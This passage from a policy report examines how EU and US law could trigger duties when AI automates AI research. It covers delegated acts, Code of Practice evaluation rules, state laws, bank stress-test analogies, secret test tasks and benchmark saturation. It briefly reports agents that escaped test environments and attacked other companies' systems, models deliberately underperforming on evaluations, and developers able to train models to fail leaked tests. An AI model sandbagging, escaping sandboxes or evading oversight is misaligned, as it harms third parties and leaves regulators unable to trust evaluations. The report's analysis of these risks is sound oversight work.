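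Designation also has a limited effect because it only brings a model under the general duties for systemic risk. Those duties already apply to the largest developers' models because of the computing they use, so designation based on a research score would add nothing for these companies. A government that wanted a specific response to automated AI research, such as an outside audit of the developer's internal use of AI, would need a separate rule.

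### Changing the criteria by delegated act

A delegated act lets the Commission amend or add to less essential parts of an EU law, using a power that the law gives it. Article 51 provides that the Commission "shall" use such acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said instead that the Commission "may" adjust the threshold or introduce additional ones. The difference matters less in practice than it seems to, because the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

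The Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting a delegated act, according to *Article 97 Exercise of the delegation*, RGPD's web copy of the procedure. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend this period by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects in time, or sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

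Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

The objection period is short for legislation, but AI models could improve considerably during it. If METR's doubling time of 131 days held, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six. The period would begin only after the Commission had chosen a benchmark, drafted the act, consulted the experts and adopted it. The consolidated law of July 2026 still gives the original threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

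The power seems wide enough for the Commission to name a research task suite as one of the benchmarks for classifying models. It would not let the Commission attach a new duty to the score, which would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The EU can respond most quickly through its scientific panel, without amending the rules. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, which advises the Commission on classifying models and on evaluation methods. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or, in the words of the Commission's *Article 90* page, poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level.

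The alert must give its reasons and the relevant facts, which may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting rule as a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes with 60 members.

The panel can weigh evidence that no fixed trigger would capture, and it does not have to wait for any score to reach a set threshold. For example, it could consider a jump on a new suite of research benchmarks together with METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work, and explain why an older suite had stopped being useful.

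After an alert, the Commission "may" request information, evaluate the model or require changes, once it has informed the board of member states' representatives, but the alert does not automatically create any duty. A determined developer could argue for a long time about whether a risk was concrete and identifiable. This would be a particular problem with automated AI research, because the harm comes through models that do not yet exist.

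### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A standardised test lets a regulator compare models, but experts need time to agree on it, and by then it may no longer reflect the state of the art.

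The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" but doesn't name any. Its list of possible methods ranges from question sets and benchmarks to trials of how much a model helps people.

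The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as whatever methods developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. The regulated companies therefore set the baseline that each of them must show it has exceeded. If they all kept using a saturated benchmark suite, the Code would still require something better, but a regulator would have to show that something better existed.

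Other requirements address problems that have distorted research suites:

| Problem | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| A weak scaffold hides a model's ability | The developer must use state-of-the-art methods to draw the ability out, including suitable scaffolds, tools and computing, and match the conditions in which it expects people to use the model |
| A model deliberately does badly | The developer must minimise this risk during evaluations |
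| Nobody outside can check a result | The report to the AI Office must explain the tests and scoring and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Evaluators have too little time | The Code gives 20 working days as suitable for most risks and methods |
| The developer judges its own model | Qualified outside evaluators must also test it, with exceptions |

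Under one exception, a developer does not need outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires a developer to update its report on a model if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations or materially improve the available methods. External validity is how well a result carries over to conditions outside the test. An audit like OpenAI's of SWE-bench Verified could therefore oblige a developer to revisit an assessment based on that suite. Even without such developments, a developer must provide an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

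### AI research automation in the Code

The Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, but not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It covers automated research mainly under loss of control, where it mentions models that improve themselves or autonomously create or improve other AI systems as possible causes.

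For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define a higher one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, and OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. On a plain reading of the Code, OpenAI would need a higher tier for cyberattacks in the framework it submits to the AI Office.

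This rule keeps thresholds ahead of models without new legislation. But it doesn't provide new tests, and a new tier is of little use until someone has a test that can show whether a model has reached it. The rule also doesn't require a separate tier for automated research, so a developer could define its loss-of-control tiers in terms of deception or evading oversight and treat research ability as background information.

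Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. For automated research, this forecast may be more useful than another pass mark, because a regulator could compare it with what happened and see whether the company tended to recognise its own progress late.

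The report on each model must describe how people have used the model, including to develop other models, and how the developer plans to use AI to improve it over the next six months. This is the closest the Code comes to mandatory reporting on AI research automation. However, developers only have to provide a description, not a common measure such as the share of research that AI leads or the resulting speed-up.

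Another weakness is that the full assessment and report are not due until the developer puts the model on the market, although lighter evaluations must continue throughout development. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came partly from unreleased models. A regulator relying on these reports would learn about such models late, or never if the company kept them for its own use.

### An exemption that depends on scores

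The Code does attach consequences to benchmark scores in one place. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks it has found acceptable if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for the risk in question, and for some models it need not publish summaries of its reports.

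Under this rule, a low score removes a duty, whereas the usual trigger imposes one when a score is high. Saturation therefore makes the rule too lenient. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks on the corrected CORE-Bench. If a developer relied on that suite and Opus 4.6 were the earlier model, every later model would meet the benchmark condition, however much better it was at research.

Small suites have a similar problem even before they saturate. A developer might argue that a rise from 34 to 39 on the same 39 tasks was within the margin of error.

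The Code limits this loophole. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the developer must allow a wide safety margin for measurement error and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A careful regulator should therefore treat uncertainty as a reason against granting the exemption. The regulator would still have to notice that a benchmark suite had stopped separating models, because nothing would seem to have changed from the scores alone.

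### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

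The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

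On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed both companies had been reporting incidents. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

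These actions all respond to incidents or check whether developers have the required processes, and none depends on a capability score. Virkkunen also told reporters that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity. However, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office included automated research in a review of technological developments, which it presented to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November.

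If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. That would let a public authority choose the tests, such as a private suite or a shadow evaluation, and replace them before the next model without naming them in the law.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and its own tests for assessing them, and must describe both in a published safety framework.

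Under SB 53, the company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If Anthropic's old threshold for an entry-level researcher had been part of its framework under the law, Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons for removing it, but could still have removed it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Automated AI research isn't on the list, although it could make any of these more likely.

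The law covers models that a company keeps for itself better than the EU's Code does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. These summaries could give early warning of automated research, but only if the developer considers such research relevant to the risks that the law defines.

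SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislature would have to pass any change. The department must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour a computing threshold over a benchmark score. The review concerns which companies the law covers, so benchmark saturation would come up only if the department proposed using scores to define a frontier model.

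New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Since amendments earlier in 2026, it has largely followed California's approach. As in California, developers write their own frameworks and choose their own tests. The act differs mainly in supervision. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and has created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

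A company can comply with several of these laws using much the same document. METR (2025) drafted an example safety framework that draws on both SB 53 and the EU's Code. Reusing a document saves work, but one poorly chosen test in it could affect the company's compliance under several laws.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These address a gap in the California and New York laws, under which a company could describe good evaluations and then run them badly. How much the audits help detect automated research depends on what auditors are asked to judge. If they check only whether a company followed its framework, they would have to approve a saturated test that the framework names. They could object if they were also allowed to judge whether the test is still informative, but they would need technical knowledge that is now concentrated in the companies themselves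 and a few other organisations.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to set standards and certify AI developers against them. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The private organisations would have chosen the tests and could have replaced them quickly. But developers would have chosen which organisation to use, and could have favoured the one with the easiest tests unless the state set a common minimum.

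AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. It would not specify any tests. Its rules would make it harder for auditors to favor a client in the hope of a job or more business. Without them, SB 315 and SB 813 would each need their own safeguards against this.

### Proposals for triggers based on scores

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines scores on a diverse set of benchmarks into a general measure of ability. The Commission's research service published the study in the series *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

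The method uses principal components analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. In its simplest form, with a single component, a model's ability is

*c* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*z*ₖ

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are its scores on *k* benchmarks, each measured in standard deviations from the average model, and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the weights. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one or a few such combinations can represent most of the differences between them. A rule could then apply to every model above a chosen value of *c*.

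A combined measure depends less on any single test than a pass mark does, but saturation still affects it. Suppose three benchmarks have equal weights, each with an average score of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points. One model scores 98%, 98% and 60%, and another scores 99%, 99% and 80%. About 91% of the difference in *c* comes from the third benchmark, because the models score almost the same on the first two. If the third also saturated, the leading models would tie, and the regulator would have to add a harder benchmark and recalculate the weights and the cut-off.

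The measure is also meant to identify the most advanced models in general, so a model could score highly on it through knowledge and mathematics while being a poor research engineer. To assess automated research, a regulator would need a separate measure built from research tasks, which could lack the broad coverage that makes the combined measure robust.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the series, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability measures with safety benchmarks for specific risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This could reduce false alarms from models that are capable but well protected. It suits automated research less well because a model that refuses dangerous requests from outsiders may still speed up its own developer's research, where its help is wanted.

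The two-month time horizon proposed in the forum post on OpenAI's red line is a more exact measure of research automation. A legislature could adopt the same threshold, but METR's time-horizon tasks could not yet reliably detect that level.

A duty to report would need less precision than a duty to halt. Developers could report the same few figures every quarter, such as the share of research tasks that agents complete, the computing power the agents use, and the estimated change in the pace of progress since a fixed date. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some such figures, but the two companies define them differently and choose when to release them.

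### A number, a power or a standard

Lawmakers can write a specific number into a statute, give an official body the power to update it, or require developers to meet a general standard such as "state of the art". These options differ in how quickly the rule can change, how easily developers can tell what it requires, and how far regulated companies can shape it in their own interest (regulatory capture).

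| Drafting choice | Example | Speed | Certainty | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number in the statute | 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 | Slow: the legislature must pass a new law | High, if developers can calculate the number themselves | Companies need only prevent a change for an outdated number to stay |
| A power to update | Delegated acts under Article 51 | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | High between updates | Companies influence which benchmarks officials choose, and when |
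| A general standard | "State of the art" in Article 55 | Immediate in principle | Low until a regulator or court interprets it | Companies' own practice becomes the accepted meaning |

The first choice can be slow, as it is in California. An ordinary state law there usually takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally become law in January 2028 at the earliest. Time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in that year at METR's estimated rate. The delay matters little for a compute threshold that only decides which companies the law covers, but it would make a pass mark on a research task suite useless if the suite saturated in the meantime.

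A power to update is faster, but only if the body that holds it uses it. Companies can also press for delay at several points in the EU's procedure, including the consultation of national experts and the extension of the objection period. They only need to persuade others that a new benchmark needs more study, not that it is wrong. But the process produces a public text, and Parliament and the Council can reject an act that seems to favour the industry.

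Of the three approaches, only the general standard can require developers to use better tests as soon as those tests exist. It therefore suits evaluations, and the EU uses it for them, but uses a numerical threshold to decide which models are covered. Its weakness is that two developers can make different choices in good faith, and a third can defend outdated tests until the regulator proves it wrong. Fines do not help much if nobody can tell beforehand what would count as a breach.

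The standard's effectiveness therefore depends on what the regulator knows. If developers supply all the evidence about which tests are still informative, they also largely decide what counts as the state of the art. Evaluators who work for the regulator, with access to unreleased models and the right to publish their findings, could contest a developer's choice of tests before the model is in use. Article 92 lets the AI Office order such evaluations, but the Office may never review a model that a company uses only for its own research.

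## Bank stress tests and the legal limits on changing or secret tests

Each year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how the country's largest banks would fare in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital each bank must hold. Congress required this stress test but left the details to the Federal Reserve, which writes a new recession scenario every year. A law on automated AI research could similarly let an agency replace benchmark tasks as they saturate. But banks have challenged the secret parts of stress testing in court, and other legal rules limit how far a regulation can rely on a test that changes or that outsiders can't read.

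### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Congress introduced the tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to reform the tests, the Act requires an annual test of every bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets. The test must show whether the company has enough capital to absorb losses in adverse economic conditions, and the Federal Reserve must publish a summary of the results. The Act requires a baseline scenario and a severely adverse one, but doesn't specify an unemployment rate or a method of estimating losses.

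The Federal Reserve has filled part of this gap with a policy statement on how it designs scenarios. It models the severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War. It first chooses a path for unemployment, then makes other variables, such as national output, broadly consistent with it. If the economy is already in a downturn, unemployment in the scenario may rise by less than usual. A formula guides how far house prices fall relative to incomes. The published scenario has 28 variables. For the 2026 test of 32 banks, RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) lists unemployment peaking at 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices falling by 39%.

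The Federal Reserve runs the scenario and each bank's data through 21 models, which project the bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters. The main result is a capital ratio, the bank's common equity divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If *r*₀ is the ratio at the start, *r*₁ is its lowest point in the projection, and *d* is a year of planned dividends as a share of the same assets, the bank's stress capital buffer is

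*r*₀ − *r*₁ + *d*

with a minimum of 2.5%. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.2% and plans dividends of 0.6% gets a buffer of 3.4%. It must hold this on top of a basic requirement of 4.5%, and the largest banks must add further surcharges. If a bank's ratio drops below its total requirement, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

| Part of the system | What it settles | How it changes |
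|---|---|---|
| Statute | Which banks face a test, how often, and that a summary is public | Congress passes a law |
| Regulation | How a result sets a bank's capital buffer | The Federal Reserve proposes a rule and considers comments |
| Policy statement | How to choose unemployment, house prices and other variables | The Federal Reserve revises it, as it did in 2019 and 2026 |
| Scenario | This year's values | The Federal Reserve writes a new one every year |
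| Models | How the scenario turns into losses | The Federal Reserve updates them, now with public comment on material changes |

An equivalent statute for AI would require a regular test of how far a developer's models can automate AI research, and would set the consequences. An agency would choose the tasks. The European Commission has a similar power through the EU's delegated acts on benchmarks, but only for deciding which models the rules cover.

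### Secret models and the banks' lawsuit

The Federal Reserve used to announce each scenario in advance but withhold much of the modelling. It feared that banks that fully understood the models would rearrange their businesses to improve their test results without reducing their risks. If the models were too lenient towards one type of asset, many banks might buy it, and a single shock could then hurt all of them. Banks might also copy the official models instead of building their own, and then all overlook the same dangers.

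The Federal Reserve (2019) agreed to publish some of its equations, the most important variables, and the loss rates its models produced for portfolios of hypothetical loans. A bank could compare those loss rates with its own estimates, but could not reproduce its own stress test result.

Five trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Federal Reserve on 24 December 2024. Banking Dive quotes their complaint that the models were "adopted in secret" and led to fluctuating, unexplained capital requirements. The Fed had promised reforms the day before, but the groups faced a January deadline for suing. They filed in case the reforms fell short, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*.

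The banks' legal argument was about procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Decisions about a single company don't need this step. According to the banks, the Federal Reserve treated each buffer as such a decision. Their case depended on the argument that the models and scenarios are general rules because they apply to every large bank.

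The court paused the case at both sides' request while the Federal Reserve worked on its reforms. The board adopted them by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), and the trade groups dropped the lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). No court therefore decided whether the undisclosed models had been unlawful, and an AI regulator could face the same argument without a precedent to settle it.

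### What public comment costs

The Federal Reserve must now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. Under the 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, it would also publish full documentation of the models each year, including equations and coefficients. The Fed argued that outside criticism would improve the models and that banks could plan better if they understood their requirements.

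TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the one dissenter, Michael Barr, thought the changes would significantly weaken the test. He worried that the test would lose credibility and no longer measure effectively whether the largest banks had enough capital. The old concern that banks will tailor their assets to the models still applies, and the full equations let them do so more precisely.

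Public comment also takes time. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and finalised them in February, with few substantial changes. The wider reforms took eleven months. The Federal Reserve (2026) froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that new requirements would come from models the public had been able to comment on. The June 2026 test went ahead without changing any bank's buffer.

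Banks could tolerate a freeze of this length because the old buffers remained in force. If an AI agency suspended a trigger while it consulted on new tasks, developers could automate much more of their research before the trigger worked again. SWE-bench Pro lasted five months as OpenAI's recommended coding test, less than half the time the stress-test reforms took. An AI agency could reduce the delay by consulting once on how it will choose tasks, then replacing individual tasks without consulting again.

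Another part of the reforms would suit AI research badly. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest annual results. If *x* is the result in a given year, the averaged result changes from one year to the next by

(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂) / 2

instead of *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁. When results vary independently around a stable level, the typical change is therefore half as large. This matches the Federal Reserve's estimate that its reforms together will reduce yearly volatility in capital requirements by about 50%. But averaging also delays any real change. On RE-Bench, the leading models' pass rate rose from 3% to 97% in a year, and a two-year average would have shown 50%.

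### Task suites inside a regulation

Federal agencies often make outside standards binding by citing them rather than reprinting them, a practice called incorporation by reference. For example, a regulation may require equipment to meet a named engineering standard. Under 1 CFR 51.1, an agency can incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, so later editions don't count until the agency amends its regulation. A regulation therefore couldn't refer to "the latest version" of CORE-Bench. If it named v1.1, it would still refer to the same 39 tasks after every leading agent had solved them.

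The Freedom of Information Act (5 USC 552) also requires the material to be reasonably available to the people it affects. Otherwise, an agency generally can't enforce it against someone who has not had actual and timely notice of its terms. A held-out task set doesn't meet the availability requirement because it is deliberately kept secret. The agency could show the tasks to the developers that the rule covers, but it most needs to keep the tasks secret from those companies.

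An agency that wrote its own suite would have to print the tasks in the regulation itself, because the Office of the Federal Register normally refuses to let agencies incorporate their own publications by reference. The Federal Reserve raised a similar possibility in 2025, when it asked whether to write its stress-test models into its regulations. That would have given banks more certainty, but every change to an equation would have required amending a regulation.

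These restrictions bind federal agencies but not Congress. A statute could require an agency to use the current edition of a privately maintained test suite, but the maintainer could then change developers' legal duties by releasing an update. Courts are wary of laws that give private organisations this much power over other companies.

European law leads to a similar result. Private standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and if a company follows one, its product is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four such standards, mostly about toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P). It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this created an overriding public interest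 in disclosing them.

Developers who follow a harmonised standard are also presumed to comply with the AI Act. If such a standard included a secret task set, anyone who wanted to read the tasks would have a strong case under the ruling. The standard could safely describe how to build and run a test, because those instructions stay useful after people read them.

### Secret tasks as evidence

The law treats a test differently if an agency uses it to gather evidence about one model instead of making it part of a rule. A regulation could define the threshold in words and describe the kinds of tasks, the conditions and the scoring, while the agency kept the tasks themselves secret. Similarly, people who take a driving theory test know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. The agency could replace the tasks without amending the regulation, as long as the new ones fitted the published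 description.

The Administrative Procedure Act leaves room for changing or secret tests because it exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections from the requirement of a trial-like hearing, even when another law calls for one. In Europe, the law on access to official documents has an exception for inspections, investigations and audits, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A private test suite that the AI Office used to evaluate one model under Article 92 would therefore be easier to keep secret than one inside a harmonised standard.

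If the agency privately decided that any model scoring 80% must undergo an audit, and applied that pass mark to every developer, the mark would function as a general rule, and a developer could make the same complaint as the banks. To avoid this, the agency could publish the mark and consult on it, or treat the score as one piece of evidence and explain each decision separately. Publishing gives developers more certainty, while case-by-case decisions are easier to adapt when a suite starts to saturate.

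American agencies must also disclose records on request unless an exemption applies. Bank regulators have a broad exemption for examination reports, but it covers only the supervision of financial institutions. An exemption for confidential commercial information might protect tasks supplied by a private evaluator, but probably not tasks that the agency's own staff wrote. A law that relied on secret tasks should therefore include its own exemption for them.

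The case for secrecy is stronger for AI tasks than it was for the Federal Reserve's stress test models, because an AI model that has trained on the answers can score higher with no change in its research ability. A bank that knows the Federal Reserve's equations still has to change its assets, or how it reports them, to get a different result. Keeping AI tasks secret may do little to slow saturation, but it makes a high score more believable.

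### Notice, appeal and audit

An agency that uses a secret test as evidence must still meet the constitutional requirement of fair procedure. In *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), the Supreme Court overturned a state commission's order because it was based partly on price trends that the commission had never disclosed and the company had no chance to rebut. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company the president had ordered to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to respond.

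How much procedure the Constitution requires depends on what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how burdensome extra safeguards would be. A regulator could therefore use a secret score to request more information with little formal procedure, but would need much more to order a company to stop training.

Before the test, developers would need to know the threshold, the types of tasks, the scoring method, and the time and computing allowed. They would also need realistic sample tasks, similar to the hypothetical loan portfolios the Federal Reserve gave banks in 2019. With samples, a developer could check whether its scaffold works with the agency's software, which would prevent many accidental failures.

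Banks can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider their capital buffers. In August 2024, it reduced Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after such a request. An appeal is harder to arrange for an AI test because the developer may need to see a task to show that it is faulty. The agency running the test could show the developer only the disputed tasks and then retire them, or it could show them to an outside expert who represents the developer but is not allowed to share them with it.

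The rules would have to specify in advance how a successful objection changes the score, because this could matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose a duty applies at 80%, and an agent solves 34 of 40 secret tasks, or 85%, but its developer argues that it took shortcuts on some of them. If the agency re-marks those tasks as failures, three successful objections lower the score to 77.5%. If it removes them from the suite instead, the developer needs 11 to get below 80%, because each removal also reduces the total number of tasks.

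Auditors independent of both the agency and the developers should check the tasks before the agency uses them and again after strong agents have attempted them, because some faults become apparent only then, as they did on CORE-Bench. Independence from the agency matters because an agency that has already acted on a score has little reason to look for faults in its own test. Once the agency retires a set of tasks, it could publish them with the old results so that outsiders could judge whether earlier decisions were sound.

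### Where the comparison with banks fails

In a stress test, banks report their loans, securities and other exposures, and the Federal Reserve calculates how each bank would fare. A bank can submit bad data, but the Federal Reserve checks the data and asks for corrections. If a portfolio's data remain too poor to use, the Federal Reserve can assign that portfolio a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of its projections for other banks. The bank's projected losses are then usually higher than they would have been with good data.

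An AI agent's score depends on its scaffold and the evaluators' effort, and a regulator has no underlying record, like a bank's loan book, from which to calculate the correct score. An agency would have to run the agent itself, with the developer's best tools, or watch the developer do so. If a developer didn't provide adequate access, the agency could make a conservative assumption, as the Federal Reserve does, and treat the model as equal to the most capable comparable one until the developer showed otherwise.

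A bank that studies the stress test wants to look stronger, because a smaller projected loss means a lower buffer, but a developer that wants to avoid a duty triggered by a high score would prefer its model to look weaker. The developer could use leaked tasks to train the model to fail, whereas accidental contamination would raise the score. An unexpectedly low score would therefore deserve as much investigation as an unexpectedly high one.

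Stress tests can become too easy as well. In the June 2026 test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any other test since the 2020 reforms, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, responded to the same results by asking whether the tests were stressful enough. But no projected fall in capital counts as a perfect score, so the measure can still distinguish banks that all stay above the required level. The Federal Reserve can also make the recession in the next test more severe, for example by raising peak unemployment from 10% to 12%, and run both scenarios on the same balance sheets to measure the effect of the change.

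The Federal Reserve could write a formula for house prices into its policy statement years in advance, but nobody has a formula for producing harder research tasks. To make a saturated task suite harder, someone has to invent new tasks and check that they still measure research ability.

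## How long the measures lasted and how a trigger could allow for it

The time a regulator has to invent new tasks depends on how long the old ones last. Since 2024, the main research suites have stayed useful for between a few months and about two years. Some stopped being useful because agents solved nearly all the tasks, others because they had faulty tasks or too few long ones.

Agents can now reach the human baseline on the day a benchmark suite comes out. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks that cover the main stages of building an AI agent, from training a language model from scratch to running models on a cluster of processors. An agent gets 4 to 12 hours per task, a minimal starting codebase and no internet access. The evaluators then compare its system with mature human-built software on the same hardware. When the suite came out in November 2026,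 Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human software on all six tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because most of the baselines are published recipes or general-purpose software that experts didn't build specifically for these tasks.

The suite is still far from saturated. Scores can rise on every task, and Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 on the overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

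### Eight suites compared

| Suite | Released | First best score | Human baseline reached | Saturated | What ended or limited its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | September 2024 | 21% | None measured | December 2025 | Ceiling, once graders corrected faulty tasks |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 16.9% | October 2025 | Unclear: leaders bunch at about 70% | Leaked answers and uninformative tasks |
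| RE-Bench, as pass or fail | November 2024 | 3% (February 2025) | November 2025 | February 2026 | Ceiling, with only seven tasks |
| PaperBench | April 2025 | 21.0% | By August 2026 | August 2026 | Ceiling, and errors by the automatic judge |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | September 2025 | 23.3% | None measured | Unclear: 80.3% after eight months | Faulty tasks, about 30% of the total |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | Not applicable | February to May 2026 | Too few long tasks, and the cost of more |
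| Anthropic's private suites | Not public | Not public | November 2025 (cut-offs in expert hours) | February 2026, as rule-out tests | Models passed most of the cut-offs |
| Singularity-Bench | November 2026 | 1.25 | At release | Not yet | Still in use |

The human baselines are only roughly comparable. The RE-Bench date is when an agent first matched the average expert in more than half of its attempts, while the MLE-bench date is when an agent first beat the median entrant in more than half of the competitions.

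MLE-bench is the hardest case to classify. Excluding agents that used feedback from the test data, the newest results are in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which reports medals in 70.7% of competitions with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours. Another agent had already reached 70.7%, and the fifth-best agent with 24 hours or less scored 64.9%. On Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, those scores give 0.94 (very high) by default, or 0.56 (moderate) if all 75 competitions count in full. The leaders are hard to separate but far from 100%, so this may be stagnation rather than saturation. A stricter pass mark would leave more room to measure progress, because no agent in the comparison won gold in more than 35% of the competitions.

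### A simple model of useful life

A score can't keep rising by the same number of points each month, because it can't exceed 100%. A common way to allow for this is to convert the success rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper limit. Log-odds are zero at 50%, 2.197 at 90% and 4.595 at 99%.

Suppose log-odds rise by the same amount *g* every month. If the best score goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂ in *m* months, then

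*g* = ( ln( *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) ) − ln( *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) ) ) / *m*

and the time from 50% to 90% is 2.197/*g* months. This window is a reasonable definition of useful life for a trigger. At 50%, agents can do enough of the tasks for a warning to be worth considering. At about 90%, a suite of 40 tasks can no longer distinguish a good agent from a perfect one.

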